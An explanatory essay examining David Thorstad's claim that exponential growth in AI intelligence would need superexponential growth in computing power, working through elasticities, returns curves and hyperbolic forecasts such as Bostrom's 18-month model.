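# Does exponential growth in intelligence require superexponential growth in computing power?

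## The claim and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to design better AI systems, which then design even better ones, until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Philosophers usually discuss it as the "singularity hypothesis", and much of their disagreement is about how fast machine intelligence could grow and how long it could keep growing at that rate.

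Part of the idea's appeal comes from the history of computers. Processing speed, memory and the number of transistors on a chip grew exponentially for decades, meaning at a roughly constant percentage rate. If a machine's intelligence rose in proportion to such quantities, exponential growth in intelligence would require only that those trends continue. Some critics reply that intelligence rises far less than proportionally, so hardware would have to grow faster than exponentially to keep intelligence growing exponentially. Whether that follows depends on exactly how intelligence rises with hardware.

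### Thorstad's argument

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in less than two pages that "exponential growth in intelligence would require superexponential growth in underlying capacities". Superexponential growth has a percentage rate that eventually passes every fixed level, so it outruns any exponential. Thorstad's premise is that the relevant kind of intelligence grows "sublinearly" in quantities such as processing speed, so doubling the speed less than doubles the intelligence. Thorstad supports this with performance data from game-playing and forecasting programs, and by arguing that it would be odd to suppose that computers have gained as much in intelligence as chips have gained in transistors. Many advocates expect intelligence to grow hyperbolically, on a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date. Hardware would then presumably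 have to grow even faster, but Thorstad does not analyze that case.

Exponential growth is the test partly because it is the least that advocates assume. Thorstad notes that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take twenty. Most advocates have therefore wanted something faster. In the model that the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9, and approaches infinity at 18. Bostrom defends the model partly by supposing that an AI system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which is about the historical pace of hardware and software combined. Thorstad again replies that intelligence grows less than proportionally with hardware, so the hardware record doesn't show how fast intelligence has been growing.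 If he is right, continuing the familiar hardware trends would not produce an intelligence explosion, or even steady exponential growth in intelligence.

The argument is one of five reasons the paper gives for doubting that an intelligence explosion will happen. The other four are that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process, and that finite resources and physical law set limits. Thorstad concludes that advocates need to give strong arguments in response, not that an explosion is impossible. A gap in this one argument would not affect the other four. Advocates have since responded. Among other replies, *Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025) answers recent critics with its own growth model.

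### Compute, returns and elasticity

Compute is computing capacity. Engineers measure it either as a rate, in operations per second, or as the total number of operations a job uses. Hardware means the machines that supply compute.

A returns curve gives the level of intelligence, on some stated scale, that each amount of compute reaches. A plot of kilos of tomatoes against litres of water, for example, is a returns curve for water. The elasticity is the percentage rise in output for a 1 percent rise in input, so if 1 percent more water brings 0.4 percent more tomatoes, the elasticity is 0.4. Returns are sublinear when the elasticity is below 1. Twice the water then brings less than twice the tomatoes. The elasticity can change along the curve, as when an extra litre helps plants a lot in dry soil but not at all in a bog, and this matters a great deal for Thorstad's inference.

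The last term, effective compute, is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Software that needs half as much computation for the same result therefore doubles effective compute. The LessWrong post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* estimates that effective compute in AI training has recently grown about tenfold a year, a figure that multiplies the growth in raw compute by the gains from better algorithms and data filtering. Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add. If hardware doubled every two years and software efficiency doubled every year, effective compute would double 1.5 times a year, or once every eight months.

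Thorstad writes about amounts of hardware. But a rule about how much effective compute an AI system needs is a rule about hardware only if software does not improve, and AI software has improved.

### Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth

Superexponential quantities can behave very differently from one another. The table compares an exponential quantity with two superexponential ones, all starting at 2 and reaching 4 after a year.

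| Years elapsed | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 8 |
| 1.9 | 7.5 | 13.3 | 40 |
| 1.99 | 7.9 | 15.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 | infinite |
| 3 | 16 | 256 | – |
| 5 | 64 | 4.3 billion | – |

The exponential quantity doubles every year. The logarithm of the double-exponential quantity doubles every year, so each year's value is the square of the previous year's. This quantity soon becomes enormous but is still finite on any given date. The hyperbolic quantity takes a year to double the first time, half a year the second time and a quarter of a year the third. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so the quantity doubles infinitely many times in two years.

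It is easy to lose sight of the middle column. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that a common way of modelling AI progress leaves it out altogether. Those models make the speed of improvement proportional to the current level raised to some power, and under that equation everything faster than exponential is automatically hyperbolic. Under other equations it isn't. Ord's example is a quantity that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continues, the growth is superexponential, and yet the quantity never reaches infinity. (It is slower, in the long run, than the double-exponential column above.)

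The difference matters in practice for hardware. One can at least calculate how many years a double-exponential requirement would stay affordable, whereas a hyperbolic requirement would exceed any hardware that could exist by a specific date.

### The square root and the logarithm

Sublinear returns come in many shapes, and two familiar ones give opposite verdicts on Thorstad's inference.

On a square-root curve, intelligence is proportional to the square root of compute. Doubling intelligence therefore takes four times the compute, just as doubling the side of a square field takes four times the land. The elasticity is one half at every level of compute. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of intelligence. Decibels work this way, since each tenfold increase in sound power adds 10 decibels, whatever the starting level.

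Now suppose that intelligence doubles every year. On the square-root curve, intelligence levels of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 require 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 units of compute, so compute must quadruple every year. Compute grows faster than intelligence, but it still grows exponentially because its percentage growth rate is constant. This calculation is not in Thorstad's paper.

If intelligence rises logarithmically with compute, gaining one point for every tenfold increase, the same five levels require 10, 100, 10,000, 100 million and 10 quadrillion units of compute. Compute has to grow tenfold in the first year, a hundredfold in the second, ten-thousandfold in the third and a hundred-millionfold in the fourth. This is double-exponential growth, which eventually outpaces growth at any fixed rate.

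The elasticity explains the difference. On this logarithmic curve, 1 percent more compute raises intelligence by about 0.22 percent at 100 units of compute, but by less than 0.03 percent at 10 quadrillion units. The required growth rate of compute is the growth rate of intelligence divided by the elasticity (with both rates compounded continuously), so it rises without limit as the elasticity falls towards zero. If the elasticity stays at one half, the required rate remains twice the growth rate of intelligence.

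The inference holds if intelligence grows as the logarithm of compute, but fails if it grows as the square root or any other power of compute with a fixed exponent. The logarithm and the square root are both "sublinear", so the premise as worded is too weak for the conclusion. If hardware doubles every two years, it grows a thousandfold in twenty years, and on a square-root curve intelligence takes forty years to grow as much. That is slower, but sustained exponential growth in hardware still produces sustained exponential growth in intelligence, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

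Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, work through a case of this kind. In their mathematical model, an AI system generates candidate discoveries, a checker filters them, and the system retrains on those that pass. Common discoveries turn up early and rare ones take longer, so under the model's assumptions the compute needed for D distinct discoveries grows as D raised to a power α, where α is greater than 1. Each discovery therefore needs more compute than the one before it. But if compute doubles at a steady pace, discoveries can also double at a steady pace, with a doubling time α times as long. With α at 1.5, compute that doubles every year supports discoveries that double every eighteen months; with α at 2, the model reproduces the square-root curve. The exponents given for different fields are placeholders, and a count of discoveries is not a measure of intelligence, so the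 model does not show how intelligence scales with compute in real AI systems. It is still a counterexample to the claim that diminishing returns make superexponential growth in compute necessary.

Many people think the logarithm describes AI well. Sam Altman (2025) wrote in *Three Observations* that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The LessWrong post roughly estimates a gain of 50 IQ points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, with a plausible range of 25 to 100. At 50 points, going from IQ 100 to 200 takes two orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of effective compute, going from 200 to 400 takes four more, and going from 400 to 800 takes another eight. At the post's estimate of one order of magnitude a year, those doublings would take two, four and eight years. For each doubling to take two years, effective compute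 would have to grow tenfold, then a hundredfold, then ten-thousandfold per year. Doubling an IQ score may not mean anything, because the scale has no natural zero, but any claim of exponential growth in intelligence needs a scale on which doubling makes sense.

Thorstad's own evidence is for a logarithmic relationship. The paper says that exponential increases in computer capacities have brought at best linear improvements in performance, which is the pattern a logarithmic curve produces over time. If the premise means logarithmic growth, it is stronger than the word "sublinear" suggests, and the conclusion follows. That seems the fairest reading, but the paper never distinguishes logarithmic from other sublinear growth, and one footnote blurs the difference. In it, Thorstad observes that scaling laws, which are fitted relations between inputs such as compute and a model's error, are power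 laws, and counts this against the singularity hypothesis because they generally fall short of proportionality. They may well do so, but that isn't enough to make the required hardware growth superexponential.

Judging a real case therefore takes more than showing that returns diminish. One has to:

1. Choose a scale for intelligence and defend it, because the same progress can follow a power law on one scale and a logarithm on another.
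2. Say what growth the forecast assumes on that scale: exponential or hyperbolic, how fast, and for how long.
3. Estimate the returns curve from data, and in particular whether the elasticity holds steady or falls as compute grows.
4. Work out from the curve how fast effective compute would have to grow.
5. Take off the share that better software supplies, and allow for AI systems that help to design their own software and chips.
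6. Compare what remains with the hardware that the economy could build and that physics permits.

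## How to calculate the hardware growth required

With one step of calculus, which Thorstad's paper does not include, we can use a returns curve to calculate how fast compute must grow to meet a forecast of intelligence. This step distinguishes sublinear curves that require superexponential growth in compute from those that require fast but not superexponential growth, and it calculates the required growth in both cases.

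### The elasticity rule

The returns curve is I = f(C), where I is intelligence on the chosen scale and C is compute, or effective compute if software is improving. We assume that more compute always increases intelligence, even if only slightly.

1. Over a short time, intelligence rises by the slope of the curve times the rise in compute: dI/dt = f′(C) × dC/dt.
2. Dividing both sides by I turns the left side into the growth rate of intelligence. Multiplying and dividing the right side by C brings in the growth rate of compute: (dI/dt)/I = (C × f′(C)/f(C)) × (dC/dt)/C.
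3. The factor C × f′(C)/f(C) is the elasticity at the current level of compute. So intelligence grows at the elasticity times the growth rate of compute.
4. Dividing by the elasticity gives the rule:

Required growth rate of compute = target growth rate of intelligence ÷ elasticity

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines the elasticity as the local slope of output against input on logarithmic axes, and notes that for a power function this slope equals the exponent everywhere. A power function therefore appears as a straight line. If the line flattens as input grows, the elasticity is falling.

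The rule works with continuously compounded growth rates, and annual percentages give the wrong answer. If intelligence doubles every year, its continuous growth rate is ln 2, or about 0.69. With an elasticity of 0.5, compute must grow at a continuous rate of about 1.39, which means quadrupling every year. Dividing the annual growth of 100 percent by 0.5 would give 200 percent, which is only a tripling. Counting doublings is easier. When the elasticity is constant, each doubling of intelligence requires 1/elasticity doublings of compute, which is two at an elasticity of 0.5 and twenty at 0.05.

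For intelligence to grow at a fixed exponential rate, compute must grow superexponentially if the elasticity tends to zero as compute grows. If the elasticity levels off somewhere above zero, the required growth rate of compute settles at the target rate divided by that value, and compute grows exponentially from then on. An elasticity below 1, meaning sublinear returns, requires compute to grow faster than intelligence, but not necessarily superexponentially. With an elasticity above 1, compute can grow more slowly than intelligence.

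The required growth rate of compute can fall over time even when returns are sublinear. Suppose that intelligence is proportional to C divided by ln C, where C is compute. Doubling compute then less than doubles intelligence, but the elasticity, 1 − 1/ln C, rises from about 0.78 at 100 units of compute to 0.96 at ten billion. As the elasticity approaches 1, the required growth rate of compute falls towards the growth rate of intelligence.

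An elasticity might also never settle. If it kept varying between 0.2 and 0.6, compute would have to grow at between 1.7 and 5 times the rate of intelligence, so exponential growth in compute would still be enough. Avestimehr and colleagues derive a scaling law for AI discoveries that allows for such variation. It places the compute needed for D discoveries between two fixed multiples of D^α, so any one year may require more or less compute than α implies, but the long-run requirement is the same.

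Mathematicians have a precise version of "levels off". A function varies regularly, with index q, if multiplying a large enough input by any factor λ multiplies the output by very nearly λ^q. A square-root curve has an index of one half, and the logarithm has an index of zero because quadrupling an enormous input increases its logarithm by only a tiny percentage. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) assumes regular variation for two functions that link an AI system's capability to its further improvement, and treats the assumption as something to test against data. It seems right to test returns curves in the same way, because the whole inference depends on whether the index is zero.

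### Four returns curves

The square root and the logarithm are the two familiar cases. Many curves lie between them, and two of those help show where exponential growth in computing power stops being enough for exponential growth in intelligence.

If intelligence follows a power law in compute, I = C^a with a > 0, the elasticity is a at every level of compute. Compute must therefore grow at a constant rate, equal to the target growth rate of intelligence divided by a. Solving for compute confirms this, because C = I^(1/a) and an exponential raised to a fixed power is another exponential. When a is small, the required rate is very high but still constant.

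If intelligence is logarithmic in compute, then I = k × ln C, where C is measured in units of the compute at which I is zero. The slope is k/C, so k cancels and the elasticity is 1/ln C. The required growth rate of compute is the target rate times ln C, so it rises as compute grows.

Ord solves the same equation for an AI system whose rate of improvement is its capability times the logarithm of its capability, and finds that capability grows double-exponentially. If intelligence is proportional to the logarithm of compute, that logarithm must grow exponentially for intelligence to do so, which means compute itself must grow double-exponentially.

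**Power of a logarithm.** If I = (ln C)^p, the elasticity is p/ln C. When p is above 1, this is higher than the logarithm's elasticity at the same level of compute, but it still falls toward zero as compute grows. With p = 2, the logarithm of compute has to double every two years for intelligence to double every year. Compute then grows more slowly than in the plain logarithmic case, but still double-exponentially.

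If intelligence grows as the squared logarithm of compute, exponential growth in intelligence requires superexponential growth in compute, even though each tenfold increase in compute adds more intelligence than the last. Starting from zero intelligence, and in suitable units, successive tenfold increases add 1, 3, 5 and then 7 points. If compute grew exponentially, a chart of intelligence over time would therefore curve upwards, and many people would call that accelerating progress.

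**Exponential of the square root of a logarithm.** The curve I = e^√(ln C) eventually grows faster than every power of ln C but more slowly than every positive power of C. Its elasticity is 1/(2√(ln C)), which tends to zero very slowly. Solving for compute gives ln C = (ln I)². If intelligence grows exponentially, ln I rises linearly, so ln C grows as the square of time. The growth rate of compute then increases by the same amount every year, whereas on the logarithmic curve it grows exponentially.

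Ord's example of monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent is this milder kind of growth, in which the quantity grows as e^(0.05t²) after t months. On the present curve, if compute and intelligence both start at 1, compute must grow this way for intelligence to grow by about 25 percent a month.

Some curves are flatter than the logarithm. If intelligence were the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, compute would have to grow as a triple exponential. With any of these curves, the compute required is still finite on every date, as long as the curve has no ceiling. An exponential target is finite on any given day, and a curve without a ceiling reaches every finite level of intelligence with a finite amount of compute.

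Ord's test for a singularity confirms this. The test is to add up the time a growing quantity spends passing through each level, all the way to infinity, and check whether the total is finite. If compute follows the elasticity rule, it reaches each level when intelligence reaches the matching level. As long as intelligence has no upper limit as compute grows, exponentially growing intelligence takes infinitely long to pass through every level, so compute does too, and there is no singularity.

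### Intelligence that doubles every year for five years

The table shows how many times larger compute must become if intelligence doubles every year for five years, a 32-fold rise overall. In the last three rows, compute starts at 10^10 units, ten orders of magnitude above the level where the logarithm is zero. The starting point doesn't affect the other rows.

| Returns curve | First year | Fifth year | All five years |
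|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1,024 |
| Power law, exponent 0.3 | 10 | 10 | about 100,000 |
| Power law, exponent 0.05 | about 1 million | about 1 million | about 10^30 |
| e^√(ln C) | about 1,250 | about 58,000 | about 5 × 10^19 |
| (ln C)² | about 14,000 | about 4 × 10^16 | about 4 × 10^46 |
| ln C | 10^10 | 10^160 | 10^310 |

In the logarithmic row, compute would have to grow by a factor of 10 billion in the first year and 10^20 in the second. If returns are logarithmic on a scale like this one, a forecast of exponential growth in intelligence is implausible even for the first year.

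The power law with an exponent of 0.05 needs only exponential growth in compute, while the curve e^√(ln C) needs superexponential growth. Yet over five years, the power law needs about twenty billion times as much extra compute. The superexponential requirement takes fifteen years to catch up, and by then both have passed 10^90. Defenders of the intelligence explosion therefore need to show more than that the requirement is exponential, because whether it can be met depends as much on the exponent as on the shape of the curve.

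A superexponential requirement can also be smaller than an exponential one for years. If intelligence grew as the tenth power of ln C, the computing power required would grow double-exponentially. From the same starting point, it would increase about 14,000-fold over five years, which is less than the power law with an exponent of 0.3 requires, and it would stay below the power-law requirement for about ten years. That it eventually becomes larger matters little for a five-year forecast. "Superexponential" describes long-run growth, whereas the forecasts at issue mostly cover years or decades.

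The figure of 10^310 also depends heavily on the starting point, unlike the power-law figures. On a logarithmic curve, intelligence is proportional to the number of orders of magnitude of compute above the zero point. Five doublings multiply that number by 32, which means adding 31 times the starting number. If we start one order of magnitude above zero, compute has to grow by a factor of 10^31, about the same as for the power law with an exponent of 0.05. The LessWrong estimate of 50 IQ points for every tenfold increase in compute would put IQ 100 two orders of magnitude above zero, for a factor of 10^62. All of these factors are enormous, but a critic who quotes one has to say where zero is, and for intelligence that isn't obvious.

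The increase in compute required for a 32-fold rise in intelligence depends only on the curve, whether the rise takes five years or fifty. A faster forecast just leaves less time to build the hardware. This is useful because advocates often state how large a rise they expect more clearly than when they expect it. Thorstad quotes Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, two advocates of the singularity hypothesis, who set a minimum target of two to three orders of magnitude above the human level. Starting from human level, a thousandfold rise requires a millionfold increase in compute on a square-root curve and a ten-billionfold increase with an exponent of 0.3. On the logarithmic curve, again starting ten orders of magnitude up, compute must grow by a factor of 10^9990.

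### From compute back to intelligence

One can also use the rule in reverse to calculate how fast intelligence grows when compute grows at a known rate. This is often more practical, since people can measure compute.

If compute grows exponentially, intelligence under a power law also grows exponentially, but more slowly, at a rate equal to the exponent times compute's growth rate. Under a logarithm, intelligence grows linearly, gaining the same number of points each year, which is a smaller percentage each time. Under the squared logarithm, it grows roughly as the square of time. Under e^√(ln C), it grows faster than any fixed power of time but more slowly than any exponential.

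*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report written mostly at Google DeepMind, concludes that continued exponential growth in effective compute may bring linear growth in capabilities, exponential growth "or anything in-between". It estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. This estimate combines hardware that gives 1.5 times as much compute per dollar each year, spending that grows 2.5 times and algorithms that become three times as efficient. The product is 11.25, which the report rounds down, and it warns that each factor is uncertain.

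Ten years at that pace multiplies effective compute by ten billion. What this buys depends almost entirely on the curve:

| Returns curve | Rise in intelligence over ten years | Over twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, exponent 0.5 | 100,000-fold | 10 billion-fold |
| Power law, exponent 0.3 | 1,000-fold | 1 million-fold |
| Power law, exponent 0.05 | 3.2-fold | 10-fold |
| e^√(ln C), from 10^10 units | 7.3-fold | 34-fold |
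| (ln C)², from 10^10 units | 4-fold | 9-fold |
| ln C, from 10^10 units | 2-fold | 3-fold |

With an exponent of 0.3, a decade of the recent trend would deliver Loosemore and Goertzel's thousandfold rise without superexponential growth in compute. If intelligence instead grew with the logarithm of compute, it would double in the same decade and rise by only another 50 percent in the next. The row for an exponent of 0.05 also shows exponential growth, but at 12 percent a year, which few people would call an explosion.

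Economists have long known that an exponential input can outrun diminishing returns. In fact, the source of most of Thorstad's evidence sets out the calculation. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, begin with a standard production function, a formula for how much output a given set of inputs yields:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × IT^γ

Here Y is output, L is labour, K is capital other than computers, IT is computing power and A is a multiplier for productivity. When γ is between 0 and 1, each extra unit of computing power adds less output than the one before. Thompson and colleagues then let computing power grow as e^(vt), so its contribution to output grows as e^(γvt). They observe that this growth more than overcomes the diminishing returns if e^(vγ) is greater than 1. This condition holds whenever v and γ are both positive.

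For example, if computing power doubles every two years, γ is 0.3 and the other inputs stay constant, output doubles every six years and eight months, indefinitely. Input and output both grow exponentially, even though returns are sublinear. Thompson and colleagues report a different pattern in the five fields they studied, where exponential increases in computing power went with linear gains. Their abstract contrasts this result with the power law that economic theory usually assumes.

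### Whether Thorstad's inference is valid

Thorstad's inference does not hold for all sublinear returns. C/ln C and every power law with an exponent between 0 and 1 are counterexamples.

Thorstad's argument needs only a small repair. His conclusion follows if intelligence grows more slowly than every positive power of compute, even the thousandth root. For intelligence to grow exponentially, compute must then eventually exceed every exponential. Logarithmic growth is slower than every positive power, so someone who accepts Thorstad's reading of the performance data can accept his conclusion too.

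However, the case for superexponential hardware growth rests only on Thorstad's performance data, which support the repaired premise if game ratings and forecast accuracy are fair scales for intelligence. His argument from transistors doesn't support the premise. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, so proportional returns would mean that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Most people will find that hard to believe. But if intelligence grew with the square root of the transistor count, the rise would be about 5,700-fold. An exponent of 0.3 would make it about 180-fold, and an exponent of 0.1 less than sixfold. Rejecting the figure of 33 million rules out proportional returns but none of these smaller increases.

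Those data also have to describe the whole path, which no finite set of measurements can guarantee. Suppose that intelligence were log₁₀ C + 0.01 C^0.1, where C is compute. The second term would add 1 percent to the first at 10^10 units of compute and 5 percent at 10^20, so anyone fitting a curve would probably choose a logarithm. By 10^40, the second term would make up most of the total. The elasticity would climb towards 0.1, and the required growth in compute would approach an exponential. Ord similarly argues that measurements over a finite range cannot settle whether self-improvement ends in a singularity, because that depends on the entire relationship between capability and its rate of increase.

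In practice, the requirement eases only after compute has grown by tens of orders of magnitude, and until then it is nearly as severe as for a pure logarithm. Evidence for a power law also calls for caution. Thompson and colleagues, crediting the economist Syverson, note that the power-law form is a linear approximation to any production function. Every smooth curve looks straight on logarithmic axes over a short enough range, so a good power-law fit across two or three orders of magnitude doesn't show that the elasticity will stay the same over the next ten.

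#### The footnote on scaling laws

The scaling laws in Thorstad's footnote are power laws for a language model's loss, which is a measure of its prediction errors. He also says there that most researchers in the field doubt current growth trends will continue, and that several inputs can be bottlenecks under the best-known laws.

The power law conceded in the footnote is for loss, so applying it to intelligence requires an assumption about how much intelligence a given reduction in loss represents. Suppose that loss falls as a power of compute. If intelligence is one divided by the loss, it grows as a power of compute, and exponential growth in intelligence requires only exponential growth in compute. If each halving of the loss instead adds the same number of points, the same scaling law makes intelligence grow as the logarithm of compute, and exponential growth in intelligence requires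 superexponential growth in compute. If loss can't fall below some floor above zero, one divided by the loss has a ceiling, so exponential growth on that scale has to stop however much compute grows.

The point about bottlenecks also helps Thorstad's argument more than he acknowledges. A scaling law's exponent for compute applies when the other inputs keep pace. If the supply of data stops growing, for instance, further compute brings smaller and smaller proportional gains, and the elasticity can fall to zero even though the underlying law contains only power terms. Anyone who cites constant elasticity against the hardware argument therefore also has to show that the supply of data will keep pace.

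The footnote does not support the sentence about superexponential growth. The proportionality that power laws fall short of comes from an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers, who supposes that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. His claim is about a feedback loop, where an elasticity of 1 is the dividing line. If a 10 percent gain in one generation brought about 5 percent in the next, then about 2.5 percent, and so on, the process would stall roughly 21 percent above where it began. Cunningham and colleagues derive the more general result that, with outside inputs held fixed, progress accelerates by itself only if the combined elasticity around the loop is greater than 1, and fizzles out if it is less than 1.

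Hardware that people build and pay for is an outside input. When an outside input drives growth, the exponent only has to be above zero for exponential growth in compute to produce exponential growth in intelligence. An exponent of 0.3 could therefore allow decades of exponential growth in intelligence if compute keeps growing exponentially, even though the same exponent could stop a self-improvement loop that has no other input. The footnote and the sentence may conflate these two thresholds, though Thorstad doesn't explain the reasoning behind either.

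Thorstad came close to drawing this distinction shortly after publication, in the comments under Riley Harris's *Summary* (2024) of the paper. Jaime Sevilla had objected that hyperbolic growth can arise even with strong diminishing returns. Thorstad replied that of course diminishing returns are not a decisive obstacle, since one can "just strengthen your growth assumptions proportionally". The exchange was mainly about returns to research. Applied to hardware, his remark is right for a power law, where multiplying the growth rate of compute by one over the exponent offsets the diminishing returns. On a logarithmic curve, the multiple has to keep growing.

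## When the required growth is hyperbolic

On a logarithmic curve, that multiple is finite on any given date, however large it becomes, and so is the compute. A critic who confuses superexponential growth with hyperbolic growth would wrongly claim that exponential growth in intelligence needs infinite hardware by some particular year.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) has names for both patterns. A growth explosion is "Type I" if growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, and "Type II" if output reaches infinity in finite time. The paper's example of Type I is an economy in which machines do every task in producing goods while technology improves at a steady rate. The economy's growth rate then rises exponentially, as the growth rate of compute does in the logarithmic case.

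People who predict a year for the singularity don't all mean the same type of singularity. Aghion and colleagues think that the writer Vernor Vinge was predicting Type II, but that the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects the singularity around 2045, seems to mean Type I. Ord mentions in a footnote that Kurzweil preferred an equation for double-exponential growth because it didn't reach infinity. A forecast like Kurzweil's therefore needs a different hardware calculation from one like Vinge's.

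A double-exponential requirement can still be harder to meet at first. The logarithmic curve requires a ten-billionfold increase in computing power in the first year, and a hyperbolic requirement can stay far below that until shortly before its end date.

### Hyperbolic targets

Compute does have to approach infinity at a finite date if intelligence does. Thorstad writes only "And hyperbolic growth? Don't ask" about this case and leaves out the calculation, which is short.

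Suppose intelligence is I = K/(T − t), where T is the end date, t is the current date and K sets the scale. Intelligence then doubles whenever the remaining time halves.

If intelligence grows hyperbolically, as I = K/(T − t), and returns to compute follow a power law, I = C^a, then the required compute is C = (K/(T − t))^(1/a). Compute also grows hyperbolically and goes to infinity at the same time T, but its exponent is 1/a instead of 1, which is steeper when returns are sublinear (a < 1). Each time the remaining time halves, compute quadruples if a = 0.5 and grows about tenfold if a = 0.3.

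With logarithmic returns, C = e^(k/(T − t)), where k is a constant that depends on the units. Each halving of the remaining time squares the compute. If k is one year, compute is 2.7 units with a year left, about 22,000 with a tenth of a year left, and about 3 × 10^43 with a hundredth of a year left. A hyperbola only grows by a fixed factor at each halving, so this curve eventually overtakes every hyperbola. Ord lists the same curve in a table of growth rates and also finds that it grows faster than any hyperbola.

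The compute requirement goes to infinity because the hyperbolic forecast makes intelligence infinite at time T. Any finite amount of compute would give a finite level of intelligence, whether intelligence grew in proportion to compute or even as its tenth power. Diminishing returns make the requirement steeper, but the objection is to the hyperbolic forecast and doesn't depend on Thorstad's premise about sublinear returns.

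Some measures are an exception because they can reach infinity with a finite amount of compute. Ord gives the mean time between failures as an example of a measure that can harmlessly go to infinity, which it does when a system reaches 100 percent reliability. A program that never makes a mistake at noughts and crosses runs on a very small computer and has an infinite mean time between mistakes, but nobody would call it infinitely intelligent. A forecast that such a measure will reach infinity could come true on ordinary hardware, but it would be a forecast about one kind of task.

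An infinite requirement also doesn't refute hyperbolic models as their advocates use them. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects the modelled quantity to reach infinity. Advocates claim only that a hyperbola could fit a substantial part of the path better than an equally simple alternative such as an exponential. Trammell and Korinek take a similar view of economic output in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. They write that physics rules out both infinite output and eternal exponential growth, so what matters is whether growth could resemble such a path until something like land or energy runs short.

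Thorstad gives the example of world population, which grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. For much of the century the growth looked exponential or even hyperbolic, and a famous 1960 model projected an infinite population by 2026. That year has come, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites has population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad's warning against extending such trends seems right, but a hyperbola can describe decades of real growth before it fails. Testing a hyperbolic forecast against hardware therefore means asking how far along the curve the forecast requires growth to continue, and how much compute that would take.

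### Bostrom's 18-month model

In Bostrom's model, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence grows a thousandfold by month 17.9 and approaches infinity at month 18. If intelligence grows with the square root of compute, compute would have to increase a millionfold by month 17.9. Even if intelligence grows in proportion to compute, a thousandfold increase would be needed by then.

Besides those two points, Thorstad gives only the first doubling, at 7.5 months. A simple formula fits all three: I = x/(2 − x), where x = 2^(t/18) and t is months elapsed. In the last few months, I is close to 26 divided by the months remaining, which is an ordinary hyperbola. The formula puts the thousandfold mark at month 17.97, so the reported 17.9 is probably rounded down. The table uses the formula to show how much compute would have to grow under three returns curves. The logarithmic curve again starts ten orders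 of magnitude above its zero point.

| Rise in intelligence | Time left before month 18 | Square root | Exponent 0.3 | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.5 months | 4 | 10 | 10^10 |
| 10-fold | 2.5 months | 100 | about 2,200 | 10^90 |
| 100-fold | 8 days | 10,000 | about 5 million | 10^990 |
| 1,000-fold | 19 hours | 1 million | 10 billion | 10^9990 |

On each curve, a thousandfold rise in intelligence takes the same increase in compute however fast it happens, but hyperbolic growth changes how much time there is to add it. On the square-root curve, compute has to grow a hundredfold in about a week to get from the third row to the fourth, and then another hundredfold within seventeen hours. If intelligence instead kept doubling every 7.5 months, the same thousandfold rise would take a little over six years, and compute would have to double about every 3.7 months throughout.

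The early part of Bostrom's path is much less demanding. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has been growing about tenfold a year. If that pace still held when the 18 months began, and intelligence grew with the square root of effective compute, effective compute would keep up with Bostrom's path for the first eight months. Intelligence would slightly more than double in that time, without any unusual change in hardware. By month 18, effective compute would have grown only about 32-fold, enough for a 5.6-fold rise in intelligence. On the logarithmic curve in the table, the same compute would raise intelligence by just 15 percent.

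These are amounts of effective compute, so better software could supply part of the millionfold increase. But software improvements would have to speed up in the same way, with most of the gain arriving in the final weeks.

### Scales with a ceiling

An exponential target can also require infinite compute by a finite date, if the scale has a highest possible value. Call this ceiling M, and suppose that the shortfall below it shrinks as a power of compute:

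M − I = B × C^(−a)

Here B and a are positive constants. An exponential target reaches M on some date T. Shortly before T, the target rises in a nearly straight line, so the permitted shortfall from M is nearly proportional to the time remaining. The compute required is therefore nearly proportional to (1/(T − t))^(1/a), which is hyperbolic growth even though the target grows only exponentially.

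For example, suppose a system now scores 50 percent on a test, and someone forecasts that its score will grow exponentially, doubling in a year. Let a be 0.2.

| Target score | When it is due | Compute, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | now | 1 |
| 75% | 7 months | 32 |
| 90% | 10.2 months | 3,125 |
| 99% | 11.8 months | about 312 million |
| 99.9% | about 13 hours before the year ends | about 31 trillion |

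Going from 50 to 90 percent means cutting the shortfall from 50 points to 10, a factor of five. When a is 0.2, compute has to grow by the fifth power of that factor, or 3,125 times. Going from 50 to 99 percent means cutting the shortfall by a factor of 50, so compute has to grow by the fifth power of 50, or about 312 million times. By the end of the year, the required compute is infinite. After that, the forecast scores exceed 100 percent, which no amount of compute can achieve.

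The result depends on the shortfall shrinking as a power of compute. If each extra unit of compute halved the shortfall instead, compute would still go to infinity at the end of the year, but it would grow by only about one unit each time the remaining time halved.

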